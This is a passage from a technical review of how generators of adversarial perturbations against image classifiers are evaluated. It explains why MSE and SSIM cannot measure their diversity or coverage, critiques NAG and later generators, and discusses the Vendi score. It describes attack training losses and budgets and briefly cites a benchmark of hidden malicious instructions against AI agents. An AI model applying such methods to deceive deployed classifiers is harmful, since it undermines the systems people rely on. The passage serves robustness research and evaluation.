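The preference for the wrong output does more damage when MSE is the training loss. Let $\delta$ be a reference perturbation drawn at random from the target distribution, let $m$ be the mean of that distribution, and let $g$ be the generator's output. Then

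$$\mathbb{E}\,\|g - \delta\|_2^2 = \|g - m\|_2^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\delta - m\|_2^2.$$

The generator controls only the first term on the right, and that term is smallest when $g = m$. If the random input $z$ is independent of the reference, the same output is best for every $z$. Training on MSE therefore rewards a generator for ignoring its random input.

Suppose the reference is drawn with equal probability from ten orthogonal solutions with values of $\pm 8$. The average of the ten has the lowest expected MSE, 57.6. The blank output has 64, and a perfect sampler has 115.2, exactly twice the minimum. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) states this doubling as a general fact about sampling from the correct distribution. The output and the reference vary around the mean by the same amount, and their variances add because they are independent.

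Whether the average still fools the model depends on the shape of the solution set. If the set is convex, the average of any solutions is also a solution. In the earlier linear example, the average of the 25 orthogonal perturbations is their shared component, $0.2\epsilon$ along the gradient, so it also fools the model. A generator trained on MSE would have perfect validity in this case but would produce none of the 25 solutions in its training data.

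Now suppose that "cat" and "sofa" lie in opposite directions, that a component of $0.2\epsilon$ in either direction changes the label, and that the reference perturbations have components of $0.5\epsilon$. If half of the references lead to each label, the components cancel and the average does not change the label. If 80% lead to "cat", the average has a component of $0.3\epsilon$ towards "cat", which is enough to change the label to "cat", but the average never produces "sofa".

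The average can also fail when the solution set is connected. If the two directions are perpendicular and each reference has a component of $0.2\epsilon$ in its own direction, the average of an even mixture has a component of $0.1\epsilon$ in each, which is below both thresholds.

*The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) describes the same problem in image restoration. In its simplest example, a signal can only be −1, 0 or 1, and an observer sees it with random noise added. The estimate with the lowest MSE can fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so it is usually a value that the signal never takes. Minimizing MSE to remove heavy noise from handwritten digits likewise produced a blurred mixture of possible digits.

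Under any score that compares an output with one reference, including SSIM, a generator that always returns the output with the best expected score does at least as well as one that varies its output. Such scores therefore permit the same collapse as training for a high loss alone. Blau and Michaeli prove a related result for image restoration, where no such score can be relied on to make the best estimates follow the distribution of real images.

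Experiments have found that real perturbations sometimes survive averaging and sometimes cancel out. In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), Menn, Feng and colleagues attacked 270 ImageNet networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the same photograph for each network, and averaged the resulting 2,700 perturbations. They then set every value of the average to $+0.02$ or $-0.02$ on the 0–1 scale, according to its sign. On four networks outside the 270, the averaged perturbations from an untargeted multi-step attack reduced accuracy from 81.8% to 13.2%. Perturbations from a single network, processed the same way, reduced it only to 63.3%.

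The experiment averages over many models and then restores the size of the averages, so it does not show that the plain average of one model's solutions would work. Averaging was less useful for targeted attacks between very different classes. There are many ways to make a car resemble a snake, for example, and Menn and colleagues report that the features from different networks tended to cancel out when averaged.

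### Why mean pairwise MSE cannot count solutions

A diversity test needs no reference. The tester draws pairs of outputs for the same image and averages the MSE between them. For independent draws $\delta$ and $\delta'$ from a generator whose mean output is $m$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{MSE}(\delta,\delta') = \frac{2}{d}\Big(\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2 - \|m\|_2^2\Big).$$

The score depends only on the average squared length of the outputs and the squared length of their mean. If a generator chooses evenly among $k$ orthogonal solutions with values of $\pm 8$, the score is $128(1 - 1/k)$, because two draws coincide with probability $1/k$ and otherwise have an MSE of 128.

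| What the generator produces | Mean pairwise MSE |
|---|---|
| One solution every time | 0 |
| One solution with 30% of its signs flipped at random | 107.5 |
| 10 orthogonal solutions, equally often | 115.2 |
| 100 orthogonal solutions, equally often | 126.7 |
| 1,000 orthogonal solutions, equally often | 127.9 |
| Two opposite solutions, equally often | 128 |
| Random signs, almost none of which fool the model | 128 |

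Increasing the number of solutions from 10 to 1,000 raises the score by only 11%. A generator with two outputs scores higher than the one with 1,000 if its two outputs are opposites, and random noise scores as high as those two.

The generator that flips signs gets a high MSE score even though all its outputs come from a single solution. Each output flips every sign with probability 0.3, so two outputs disagree at a given value with probability $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. Each disagreement adds a squared difference of $16^2 = 256$, so the average MSE between two outputs is 107.5. Every output has a cosine of about 0.4 with the original solution. If that solution follows the gradient's sign, then in the linear model each output keeps about 40% of the largest possible rise in loss. When 20% is enough to change the label, nearly all of the outputs work, and they do so by the same mechanism.

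Sampling error makes the higher scores even harder to interpret. With 100 independent pairs, a generator that has 100 equally likely orthogonal solutions has a 37% chance of producing no identical pair. Its measured score would be exactly 128, and it would look as varied as a generator with 1,000 or a million solutions.

### SSIM between perturbations

SSIM between outputs has a further problem, which is that the result depends heavily on how the tester prepares the images. Consider two independent perturbations with values of $\pm\epsilon$, and assume that every window has a mean of zero and a covariance of zero. The first factor of SSIM is then 1, and the second is

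$$\frac{C_2}{2\epsilon^2 + C_2}.$$

At $\epsilon = 8$ this is $58.5/186.5 \approx 0.31$, and at $\epsilon = 2$ it is $58.5/66.5 \approx 0.88$. The two perturbations are equally unrelated in both cases, and they look similar at $\epsilon = 2$ only because the constant $C_2$ outweighs their variance.

Faint perturbations are hard to see, so researchers often stretch them to the full range of 0 to 255 for display. If the tester computes SSIM on the stretched versions, the score drops to 0.002. The tester could also add the perturbations to the photograph and compare the two perturbed images. In a textured patch with a variance of 2,000, the photograph then dominates, and two orthogonal perturbations score

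$$\frac{2 \times 2{,}000 + 58.5}{2 \times 2{,}064 + 58.5} \approx 0.97.$$

The table shows how much the preparation matters, again assuming that the two patches have equal means.

| Images that the tester compares | Identical perturbations | Orthogonal | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations at $\epsilon = 8$ | 1 | 0.31 | −0.37 |
| Perturbations at $\epsilon = 2$ | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Perturbations stretched to 0–255 | 1 | 0.002 | −0.996 |
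| Textured photograph plus perturbations at $\epsilon = 8$ | 1 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The same pair of perturbations can be reported as having an SSIM between outputs of 0.97, which might seem to show mode collapse, or 0.002, which might seem to show great diversity.

An actual implementation gives different values, because the average of $\pm 8$ noise over a small window is rarely exactly zero, and SSIM's brightness factor is most sensitive near zero, as in the black image example. With the standard window, these small means reduce the expected score from 0.31 to about 0.2. Adding 128 to both perturbations, so that an image file can store them, brings the score back to about 0.3 without changing the MSE between them.

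The figure of 0.97 applies only to textured areas. *Understanding SSIM* compares a photograph plus a checkerboard of $+6$ and $-6$ with the same photograph plus the reversed checkerboard. People can hardly tell the two images apart, but their SSIM scores are very low, and negative at many pixels. The formula gives about −0.10 for this pair in a perfectly flat area and 0.97 where the variance is 2,000. The score for a whole photograph therefore depends on how much of it is sky or plain wall, even when the perturbations stay the same.

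Measuring diversity with SSIM comes from research on image generators. In *Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs*, Odena, Olah and Shlens (2016) used MS-SSIM, which repeats the SSIM comparison at coarser resolutions. They averaged it over 100 random pairs of generated images from each class and treated a high average as a sign of collapse. *Gaussian Mixture Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Datasets* (2018) scores diversity as 1 minus the mean MS-SSIM, and *Deep Generative Models for 3D Medical Image Synthesis* (2024) still lists SSIM among measures of diversity.

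Odena and colleagues wrote that they were "abusing" a metric made for comparison with an original, and that it would be a poor proxy for the entropy of the generator's distribution. They also said that they would have been more concerned if most scores had been close to zero. Unrelated perturbations do score close to zero after stretching, so the metric can barely distinguish a set with ten kinds of perturbation from one with a thousand.

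*Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) reports that, for photographs, MS-SSIM reliably detects large-scale collapse but misses smaller effects, such as a loss of variation in colour or texture. This is a serious weakness for judging perturbations, which often consist almost entirely of colour and texture.

### Orthogonal perturbations that share a pattern

Even a correctly computed MSE can make closely related perturbations look unrelated. For example, vertical stripes two pixels wide repeat the signs $(+,+,-,-)$ in every row. Shifting the pattern one pixel to the right gives $(-,+,+,-)$, which agrees with the original at half of the values. The two perturbations are orthogonal, and at $\epsilon = 8$ their MSE is 128. Shifting the pattern one more pixel reverses every sign of the original and raises the MSE to 256. A person would see the same stripes in all three perturbations.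 Convolutional networks apply the same filters across the whole image, so all three might well affect them in similar ways.

Something like this may have happened with universal perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five for GoogLeNet under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 10, shuffling the images used to build them before each run. No pair had a cosine similarity above 0.1, which they took as evidence of diversity, though they also observed that all five show a similar pattern. If nearly all the values were at the limit of the budget, a cosine of 0.1 would correspond to an MSE of 180, compared with 200 for orthogonal perturbations. By that measure the five are almost unrelated. Neither the cosine nor the visual resemblance shows whether they fool the network through different mechanisms.

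Noise can similarly hide a shared component. Menn and colleagues compared the perturbations that three gradient-based attacks produced for the same photograph, within the area covered by the main object. The average cosines between attacks ranged from 0.13 to 0.31 when each attack used a single network. Averaging over the 270 networks raised them to 0.40–0.58, and including the noisy copies of each photograph raised them further, to 0.43–0.64.

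For perturbations scaled to a mean square of 64, these cosines correspond to an MSE of 88 to 111 before averaging and 46 to 73 after averaging with the noisy copies. The averaged perturbations also had recognisable content. People who saw only the perturbation from one of the attacks picked the original photograph's label from a list of 20 about 81% of the time. Menn and colleagues tested perturbations from a single network with a classifier instead of people, and it did no better than chance.

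The attacks evidently had more in common than the distances between individual perturbations suggested, but their averages still differed. If the attacks differed only by independent noise, averaging over 270 networks should have brought the cosines close to 1. The remaining gap suggests that each attack also has its own systematic bias. Because the averages combine many networks, they are better evidence of what attacks on different networks share than of the solution set of any one network.

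### What the scores can establish

Both measures can detect exact collapse. An MSE of zero means that two outputs are identical, and *DSSIM* (2022) notes that an SSIM of 1 means the same. If all outputs for one image are identical however $z$ varies, the generator is ignoring its random input. The test should use the perturbations themselves, before any conversion to grey or rounding to whole pixel values, since either step can make different perturbations look identical. Reporting the whole range of pairwise values is also better than reporting the mean, because a few exact repeats among many distant pairs barely change the mean.

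Comparing the MSE with the budget also makes near-copies easy to recognise. For sign-valued perturbations at $\epsilon = 8$, an MSE of 2 means that the signs differ at fewer than 1% of the pixel values. Recognising near-copies from SSIM also requires the variance of the images, because a score of 0.97 could come from near-copies or from orthogonal perturbations on a textured photograph.

If the mean pairwise MSE of sign-valued outputs is well below $2\epsilon^2$, the outputs have a common component. The squared length of the mean output, as a share of each output's squared length, is $1 - \text{MSE}/(2\epsilon^2)$. For the generator that flips signs, this share is 16%. A full score of 128 does not show that the outputs are varied, because two opposite perturbations have a mean of zero and also score 128.

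Counting the kinds of perturbation in a set requires a measure other than MSE or SSIM. Mopuri and colleagues point to the variety of wrong labels the perturbations cause, while *The Vendi Score* (2022) estimates an effective number of distinct items from the similarities between them. That estimate depends on how the tester defines similarity. Pixel distance, for example, would treat the shifted stripes as unrelated.

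## Generators built to produce many perturbations, and the evidence offered for them

Many early generators returned one perturbation per image. Mopuri and colleagues designed NAG (Network for Adversary Generation) to produce every variety of universal perturbation that fools a given classifier. They report high fooling rates, a wide range of wrong labels, smooth changes between outputs and visibly different patterns. These results are good evidence of validity and some evidence of diversity, but they barely test coverage or calibration.

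### Training without examples

NAG adapts the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network turns random numbers into images while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell those images from real ones. Training a discriminator requires real examples, but Mopuri and colleagues had no collection of universal perturbations, so they replaced the discriminator with the frozen classifier.

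The generator takes ten random numbers, each drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and outputs a colour perturbation of 224 by 224 pixels. Its last step maps every value to between −10 and 10 on the 0–255 scale, so all outputs stay within the $\ell_\infty$ budget.

In each training step, a batch of images receives a batch of perturbations, one each. If $c$ is the label of the clean image and $q'_c$ is the probability that the classifier gives $c$ after the perturbation, the fooling loss is

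$$L_f = -\log(1 - q'_c).$$

It is 2.3 when $q'_c = 0.9$ and 0.1 when $q'_c = 0.1$. A single strong perturbation could satisfy this loss, so NAG also shuffles the perturbations within the batch. Image $x_n$ then has its own perturbation $\delta_n$ and a second one, $\delta_{n'}$, and the diversity loss compares their effects:

$$L_d = -\sum_n d\big(f(x_n + \delta_n),\, f(x_n + \delta_{n'})\big).$$

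Here $f$ is the classifier's list of class probabilities, and $d$ is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The total loss is $L_f + \lambda L_d$, with $\lambda = 1$ in the main experiments.

If $\delta_n$ makes the classifier confidently label an image of a dog "cat" and $\delta_{n'}$ makes it confidently label the same image "sofa", the distance is close to 1. If both lead to "cat", the distance is close to 0, even when the two perturbations differ at every pixel. The diversity loss therefore rewards variety in the classifier's predictions. In a linear model, the part of a perturbation that doesn't change the class scores doesn't affect either loss, so a generator that kept this part constant could score as well as one that varied it. This suits a researcher who cares about mechanisms, but it means the loss does not single out one target distribution.

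The reward also levels off quickly. If a generator's perturbations make the classifier confidently assign an image each of $k$ wrong labels equally often, two independent draws produce the same label with probability $1/k$, so the average distance is $1 - 1/k$. This is 0.9 for ten labels and 0.99 for a hundred.

### Fooling rates

Mopuri and colleagues drew 100 perturbations from each network's generator and tested them on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The last column gives the rates for the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which computes one perturbation at a time.

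| Network | NAG, mean fooling rate | Standard deviation | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 94.10% | 1.84 | 93.7% |
| CaffeNet | 96.44% | 1.56 | 93.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 90.37% | 1.55 | 78.9% |
| VGG-16 | 77.57% | 2.77 | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 83.78% | 2.45 | 77.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 87.24% | 2.72 | 84.0% |

Averages over 100 random draws are better evidence of validity than a few selected successes would be. But whether an output is valid depends on the fooling rate required of a solution. If the fooling rates for VGG-16 are normally distributed, about 82% of NAG's outputs are solutions when the required rate is 75%, but only about 19% are when it is 80%.

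A generator that always produced the same effective perturbation could match every mean in the table. The standard deviations rule out such a generator, since identical perturbations would have identical rates, but a generator with only a few distinct outputs could produce the same spread.

Another experiment shows that the fooling rate is a poor measure of variety. Mopuri and colleagues trained three versions of NAG against VGG-F, each measuring the diversity loss at a different layer of the classifier. Over ten training runs each, the versions averaged fooling rates of 93.86%, 94.80% and 93.57%. They chose the third, which used the class probabilities, because its patterns looked the most varied. They took the small differences in fooling rate between runs, about 0.1 percentage points, as a sign that the generator models the distribution faithfully. But two generators with no outputs in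 common could have the same average fooling rate.

### What a label count measures

To measure diversity, Mopuri and colleagues added each of ten NAG perturbations to the 50,000 photographs and recorded VGG-F's predictions. They averaged the ten histograms of predicted labels and counted the labels needed to cover 95% of the predictions. The count was 257 for NAG and 173 for the earlier method. They attribute the difference to the diversity loss, which they say pushes the generator to explore different regions of the solution set.

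The label count mixes variety among the perturbations with variety in the labels each one produces, because one universal perturbation can give different images different wrong labels. The paper does not report how many of the earlier method's perturbations were used to get the figure of 173, and a single one may be enough. A count of 257 could come from ten near-copies that each spread the images over the same 257 labels, or from ten very different perturbations that each led to about 26 labels the others did not.

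Entropy can separate the two kinds. Write $h_1, \dots, h_{10}$ for the ten label histograms, $\bar h$ for their average, $H$ for entropy and $D$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Then

$$H(\bar h) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i} H(h_i) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i} D(h_i \,\|\, \bar h).$$

The first term on the right is the variety that each perturbation produces across images, and the second is the difference between perturbations. A count based on $\bar h$ reflects only the sum of the two terms. Separate counts for each of the ten perturbations would have helped show which kind of variety NAG had increased.

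Even the second term can miss real differences. One perturbation might cause dogs to be labeled as domes and cars as otters, while another causes dogs to be labeled as otters and cars as domes. With equal numbers of dogs and cars, the two histograms would be identical. Comparing labels image by image avoids this problem. The paper's appendix has one such example, in which four perturbations from a generator trained against seven networks lead GoogLeNet to give the same photograph four different labels.

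Another weakness of the count is that a perturbation with no effect scores best. The test set holds 50 photographs of each of the thousand classes, so a perfect classifier would need 950 labels to account for 95% of its predictions on clean images. Any photograph whose predicted label a perturbation fails to change adds to the apparent diversity. This hardly affects the comparison on VGG-F, where the two methods have nearly equal fooling rates, but it matters when the fooling rates differ.

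### The weight on diversity

The fooling rates do differ in an experiment on ResNet-50, in which Mopuri and colleagues varied the weight $\lambda$ on the diversity loss.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Fooling rate | Labels covering 95% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.04% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.64% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.26% | 348 |

At $\lambda = 10$, 23.74% of the predictions match those for the clean images. If the clean predictions are spread evenly, each label can account for at most 0.1% of all predictions through unchanged images. The counted labels must cover at least 95% of all predictions, so unchanged predictions covered by these labels must make up at least 18.74% of the total. This takes at least 187 labels, even if every fooled image received the same wrong label. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the same calculation gives a minimum of 60. From $\lambda = 0.1$ to $\lambda = 10$, the minimum rises by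 127 and the count by only 95, so weaker perturbations could account for the whole increase in the count.

The diversity loss may encourage the generator to produce some perturbations that fail to fool the classifier. If one perturbation fools the classifier on an image and another leaves the correct label in place, the distance between the two outputs is close to 1, as large as the distance between two different wrong labels. The fooling loss penalises the failed perturbation, but its relative influence shrinks as $\lambda$ grows.

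Whatever the labels mean, the three settings produced three different output distributions from the same classifier and the same budget, so at most one of them can match any given target distribution. Mopuri and colleagues chose $\lambda = 1$ to give the two losses equal importance, but the losses have different scales, because the cosine distance between two lists of probabilities cannot exceed 1 and the fooling loss has no upper limit. They also describe $\lambda$ as an adjustable setting that trades fooling for variety, which is more accurate than the claim that NAG captures an unknown distribution.

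### Interpolation and visual variety

Researchers often test an image generator by moving its random input gradually from one point to another. Smooth, meaningful changes in the images suggest that the network has not just memorised its training examples. Mopuri and colleagues generated perturbations at ten points on the line between two random inputs and measured the fooling rate of each. For ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, the patterns changed gradually and the fooling rates stayed high. For GoogLeNet, circles faded as curtain-like folds appeared, followed by waves. Mopuri and colleagues conclude that NAG models the distribution of perturbations faithfully.

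One would expect gradual change from a generator that is a continuous function of its input. The steady fooling rates are more informative, because they are evidence that perturbations between random draws also work. They also suggest that paths of working universal perturbations join some of NAG's outputs. But the test examines only perturbations that the generator produces, so it cannot detect missing ones, and a generator that produced the same working perturbation for every random input would pass.

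If the solution set has separate pieces, a perfect result would show that the generator misses some of them. The random inputs fill a ten-dimensional cube, which is connected, so the outputs of a continuous generator also form a connected set. If every output works, they must all lie in the same piece. Mopuri and colleagues had some reason not to worry about this, since they cite earlier evidence that perturbations occupy large contiguous regions, but interpolation cannot test that assumption.

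The ten random numbers NAG takes as input also limit its coverage. Its outputs form a surface of at most ten dimensions in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The solution set has volume in that space, because a universal perturbation that comfortably exceeds the required fooling rate normally still exceeds it after a small change. NAG's outputs therefore fill none of that volume, and no setting of its weights could reproduce a uniform distribution over the set. A curved surface can still pass close to many different kinds of solution, so a coverage claim is useful only if it defines how close an output must be to a solution to cover it. Mopuri and colleagues got similar fooling rates with 50 and 100 random numbers, but preferred ten because the patterns looked more varied.

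They also offer visual variety as evidence, showing several NAG perturbations for GoogLeNet that look clearly different beside several from the earlier method that look alike. However, they had already used appearance to choose both the size of the random input and the layer for the diversity loss, so this variety is not an independent check. They state that repeated runs of the earlier method give perturbations that are very close in space. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had measured cosines of at most 0.1 between such perturbations for GoogLeNet, so the perturbations are far apart in pixel space even though they look similar.

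Mopuri and colleagues could not have used the standard tests for image generators, which compare the output with real examples. They might have collected some by running the earlier method many times, but that collection would have had the method's biases. And one of their aims, supplying varied perturbations for adversarial training, doesn't require generating them in the right proportions. A generator that finds useful new perturbations can be valuable for that purpose even if it leaves out many others.

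### What later generators learn from

Later designs differ in what they learn from, which largely determines what their creators can test. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, trained a generator of universal perturbations without photographs. Kim, Hong and Yoon (2022), in *Diverse Generative Perturbations on Attention Space for Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, aimed for perturbations that transfer to other networks. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* uses a generator to train a more robust classifier. Beerens, Higham and Higham (2025), in *Deceptive Diffusion*, trained a generator on images that an attack had altered.

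| Generator | Learns from | Random input | Evidence about variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAG, Mopuri and colleagues | Photographs and a frozen classifier | 10 numbers | Label count, interpolation, appearance |
| *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* | Synthetic images and a frozen classifier | 10 numbers | Label count, interpolation, appearance |
| Kim, Hong and Yoon | Photographs and a frozen classifier | 16 numbers | Plot of internal features, effect on adversarial training |
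| *A unified Bayesian framework* | Images and the classifier in training | Gaussian noise at each pixel | Effect on adversarial training |
| Beerens and colleagues | 51,918 successfully attacked images | An image of pure noise | Label frequencies compared with the attack's |

*Ask, Acquire, and Attack* makes its synthetic images by adjusting random noise until the classifier confidently assigns it to a chosen class. It makes ten images for each of the thousand classes, then trains a generator on them with NAG's fooling loss and nearly the same diversity loss. Its label count on VGG-F is 212, compared with NAG's 257. The two methods use the same target network, budget and weight on diversity, and differ mainly in their training images, so the output distribution depends on the training images as well as on $\lambda$.

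Kim, Hong and Yoon measure diversity by comparing attention maps, which highlight the features behind a prediction. Their diversity loss trains the generator so that two random inputs lead to different maps for the same photograph. Their perturbations, computed on Inception-v3, fooled an ensemble of four other networks 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.6% for the best earlier method.

The choice of diversity measure had a large effect. On a different source network, success against the other networks was 74.8% when the loss rewarded differences between pixels, 82.5% for differences between internal features and 85.9% for differences between attention maps. The weight on the diversity loss was also set to the value that transferred best. These choices are sensible for an attacker, but they select a distribution for how well its perturbations transfer and provide no evidence that it matches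 the solution set.

As evidence of variety, Kim, Hong and Yoon plot the internal features of their adversarial images in two dimensions. The points are widely spread, while those from an earlier attack form a dense cluster. The plot supports the claim that their generator is more varied than that attack, but it doesn't show how much of the solution set either one reaches.

The Gaussian generator in *A unified Bayesian framework* has a more limited design, because its distribution for each image has a single peak. For example, an MNIST image might have two families of solutions, at $+0.5\epsilon$ and $-0.5\epsilon$ along a direction that involves all 784 pixels equally. A Gaussian centred between them needs a standard deviation of about $0.5\epsilon$ along that direction to reach both. Because the noise is independent at each pixel, its typical length would be $0.5\epsilon \times \sqrt{784}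 = 14\epsilon$, far over an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon$. To stay within the budget, the Gaussian has to be centred near one family and miss the other.

The training objective does not encourage the distribution to spread out either, since the generator is trained only to raise the classifier's loss. The framework also allows mixtures of several attacks, whose distributions can have more than one peak.

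### Variety and adversarial training

Some evidence supports the claim that varied perturbations help adversarial training, but most of the reported gains are small or hard to interpret. In *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, training the classifier for two passes on half clean and half perturbed data reduced the generator's success rate from 75.28% to 62.51%. A generator retrained against the new classifier reached 68.72%, and further repetitions did not make the classifier much more robust. Poor coverage cannot fully explain this limited robustness, because the classifier remained vulnerable even to the generator that had supplied its training perturbations.

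Kim, Hong and Yoon trained classifiers with and without their diversity loss, and the loss raised accuracy under four attacks by an average of 3.24 percentage points. But they computed the test perturbations on an ordinary classifier and then tested the trained classifiers on them. An attacker who targeted the trained classifiers directly would probably do better, so the gain may not hold against direct attacks.

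In the MNIST experiments of *A unified Bayesian framework*, a classifier trained on equal parts of clean images and the Gaussian generator's output had 60% accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack. Training on a mixture of random noise and three one-step attacks with different loss functions gave 70%. This fits the idea that a single-peaked distribution misses useful perturbations, but the training sets also differed in other ways, such as perturbation strength.

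*Phantomware* (2026) found a similar benefit from variety in malware detection. Some attacks produced many altered malware samples, but these improved detection less than smaller, more varied sets did because they were too alike. Like the image studies, *Phantomware* does not test whether a generator produces each kind of perturbation in the right proportion.

### A generator with examples to compare

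Beerens and colleagues came closest to a calibration test. They ran an $\ell_2$ PGD attack on all 60,000 MNIST training images and succeeded on 86.5%, producing 51,918 adversarial images. They then trained a diffusion model, a network that creates images by removing noise step by step, on these adversarial images with their original labels. If the model is given the label 3, it should generate an image that looks like a 3 but that the classifier classifies as another digit.

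The classifier disagreed with the requested label on 93.6% of 1,000 generated images. It disagreed on only 0.5% of images from a diffusion model trained on clean digits, so poor drawing does not explain the result. Comparing the generated images with the known examples used for training reveals a mismatch, because the classifier misclassified every training image but classified 6.4% of the generated ones correctly.

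The model generates a complete new image instead of altering an existing one. Without a clean original to subtract, nobody can recover a perturbation or check its size. The training set also has only one adversarial version of each image, so at best the model learns how PGD's results vary across handwritten digits, not the distribution of all perturbations that work on a single image.

Beerens and colleagues counted how often each digit was misclassified as each other digit, both for the generated images and for the attack. The correlation between the two sets of frequencies ranged from 0.79 for the digit 3 to 0.98 for the digit 5. The model was trained without the wrong labels, so these correlations are evidence that it learned the attack's pattern of errors.

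But high correlation does not guarantee matching frequencies. Suppose the attack gives one label 55% of the time and each of the other nine 5%, while the generator gives the first label 91% of the time and each of the others 1%. The correlation is exactly 1, although the generator produces each rare label only one-fifth as often as the attack does. The published comparison also includes the attack's failures, which were not in the training set. The high correlations are also in some tension with the paper's suggestion that such a model could find errors that ordinary attacks rarely produce.

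Beerens and colleagues also used a Fréchet distance, which compares the averages and spreads of two sets of image features. They found that the generated images and the attacked images were about equally far from clean MNIST, and took this as a sign that the model imitates the attack well. But two sets can be equally far from a third and still differ from each other. If both have a Fréchet distance of $F$ from the clean images, the distance between them can be anything from 0 to $4F$, because this measure is the square of an ordinary distance. Comparing the generated images directly with attacked images would have been more informative, ideally using attacked images that the model had not trained on.

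In another experiment with a clearer target, they trained six models on data in which 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the images were adversarial. The classifier's accuracy on the generated images fell roughly in proportion to the adversarial share. The models therefore reproduced a known frequency fairly well, although the experiment only distinguished adversarial images from the rest and did not measure the proportions within the adversarial group.

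### Generators from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has mostly improved other qualities. *TAIGen* (Roy, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports a diffusion-based attack that is ten times faster than earlier ones and has a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels. That ratio measures how visible the change is and depends only on the MSE, with 30 decibels corresponding to an MSE of 65 on the 0–255 scale. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) compares methods by fooling rate, and *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) emphasises lower visibility and higher success.

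*ScoreAdv* (2025) describes a generator that can produce an unlimited number of adversarial images. This doesn't show good coverage, because a narrow Gaussian around a single perturbation can also produce an unlimited number while covering very little of the distribution. The generator in *The Power of Many* (2025) becomes a deterministic function of the image after training, so it finds at most one adversarial perturbation per image.

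*Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a survey of 50 papers, mostly on attacks that use diffusion models, suggests that these priorities are typical. All 50 papers used attack success rate. The survey's own framework has five dimensions: success rate, transfer to other models, number of queries, fluency of the text and ability to evade defences. Neither diversity nor coverage is among them. The survey lists diversity measures only for text, such as the number of clusters in the outputs.

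Ordinary image generators are held to a stricter standard because their developers can compare the output with real photographs. For example, *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) reports recall of 0.56 to 0.62 on ImageNet, where recall estimates how much of the real data a generator can produce. An attack study can also measure coverage if it first lists the kinds of attack that count. *AutoPI* (2026), which tests hidden malicious instructions against AI agents, defines coverage as the share of techniques on a fixed list that succeed at least once, and compares attackers at equal sample sizes.

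Huan and colleagues (2025) address the pass-or-fail problem in *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching via Randomized Exploration*. Their generator first learns from a sample of the target distribution. It then adds random noise to the last steps of generation, uses a yes-or-no test to check whether each result belongs to the allowed set, and reinforces the steps that produced results in the set. On synthetic problems, including some where the set is in separate pieces, they had chosen the target distribution, so they could check both membership and the match to the target. They had no such sample for adversarial images, so they trained the generator on clean images and used the classifier's answers to steer it towards images the classifier gets wrong.

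## Measures of diversity and coverage, and where they fail

The average distance between a generator's outputs is nearly the same whether it produces ten kinds of perturbation or a thousand. Researchers have several better measures for evaluating ordinary image generators, and most would also work on perturbations. Some need only the generator's outputs, so they can measure diversity but not coverage. The others compare the outputs with a reference sample, a collection of working perturbations obtained independently of the generator.

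### The Vendi score

Ecologists describe a population by its effective number of species, which is the exponential of the entropy of the species' shares. *The Vendi Score* extends this idea to items that have no species labels. The tester chooses a function that gives the similarity of any two outputs, with 1 for identical ones, and enters the similarities of all pairs of $n$ outputs in an $n \times n$ matrix $K$. The function must guarantee that $K$ has no negative eigenvalues. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ are the eigenvalues of $K/n$, the score is

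$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

The eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can be treated as the species' shares. Suppose the outputs form $m$ equally common kinds, with a similarity of 1 within each kind and 0 between kinds. Then $K/n$ has $m$ eigenvalues equal to $1/m$ and the rest are zero. The score is $m$, so going from 10 kinds to 1,000 multiplies it by 100. However, the score cannot exceed $n$, so the tester needs enough outputs. With 1,000 draws from 1,000 equally common kinds, the score is only about 560, because some kinds appear several times and others not at all.

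The score also falls when some kinds are rarer than others. If each family counts as one kind, a generator that returns "cat" perturbations 99 times in 100 and "sofa" perturbations once scores 1.06, compared with 2 for an even split. A higher score is not always better. If the target distribution is split 90/10, a generator that matches it exactly scores 1.38, lower than one that splits evenly.

Noise also gets a high score. With cosine as the similarity function, 1,000 random sign patterns the size of a CIFAR-10 image score about 850, although almost none of them fool the model. The earlier generator that flips 30% of one solution's signs scores about 450. Two exactly opposite perturbations have the largest possible MSE but score 1, because each is a multiple of the other.

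*The Vendi Score* recommends using the score alongside a measure of quality. Quality is easy to measure for perturbations, since the tester can run the classifier and discard every output that fails to fool it. This removes the random noise but keeps nearly all of the sign-flipping generator's outputs.

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) compared 21 measures that need only the outputs, including the Vendi score. Using simulated data and text, they varied one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how different the categories were. For each property they built five datasets of 10,000 items and checked whether each measure moved in the right direction. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three properties. Graph entropy, which first links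 the items into a network, did best overall. This ranking may not hold for perturbations, but it is further evidence against relying on mean pairwise distance.

### The birthday test

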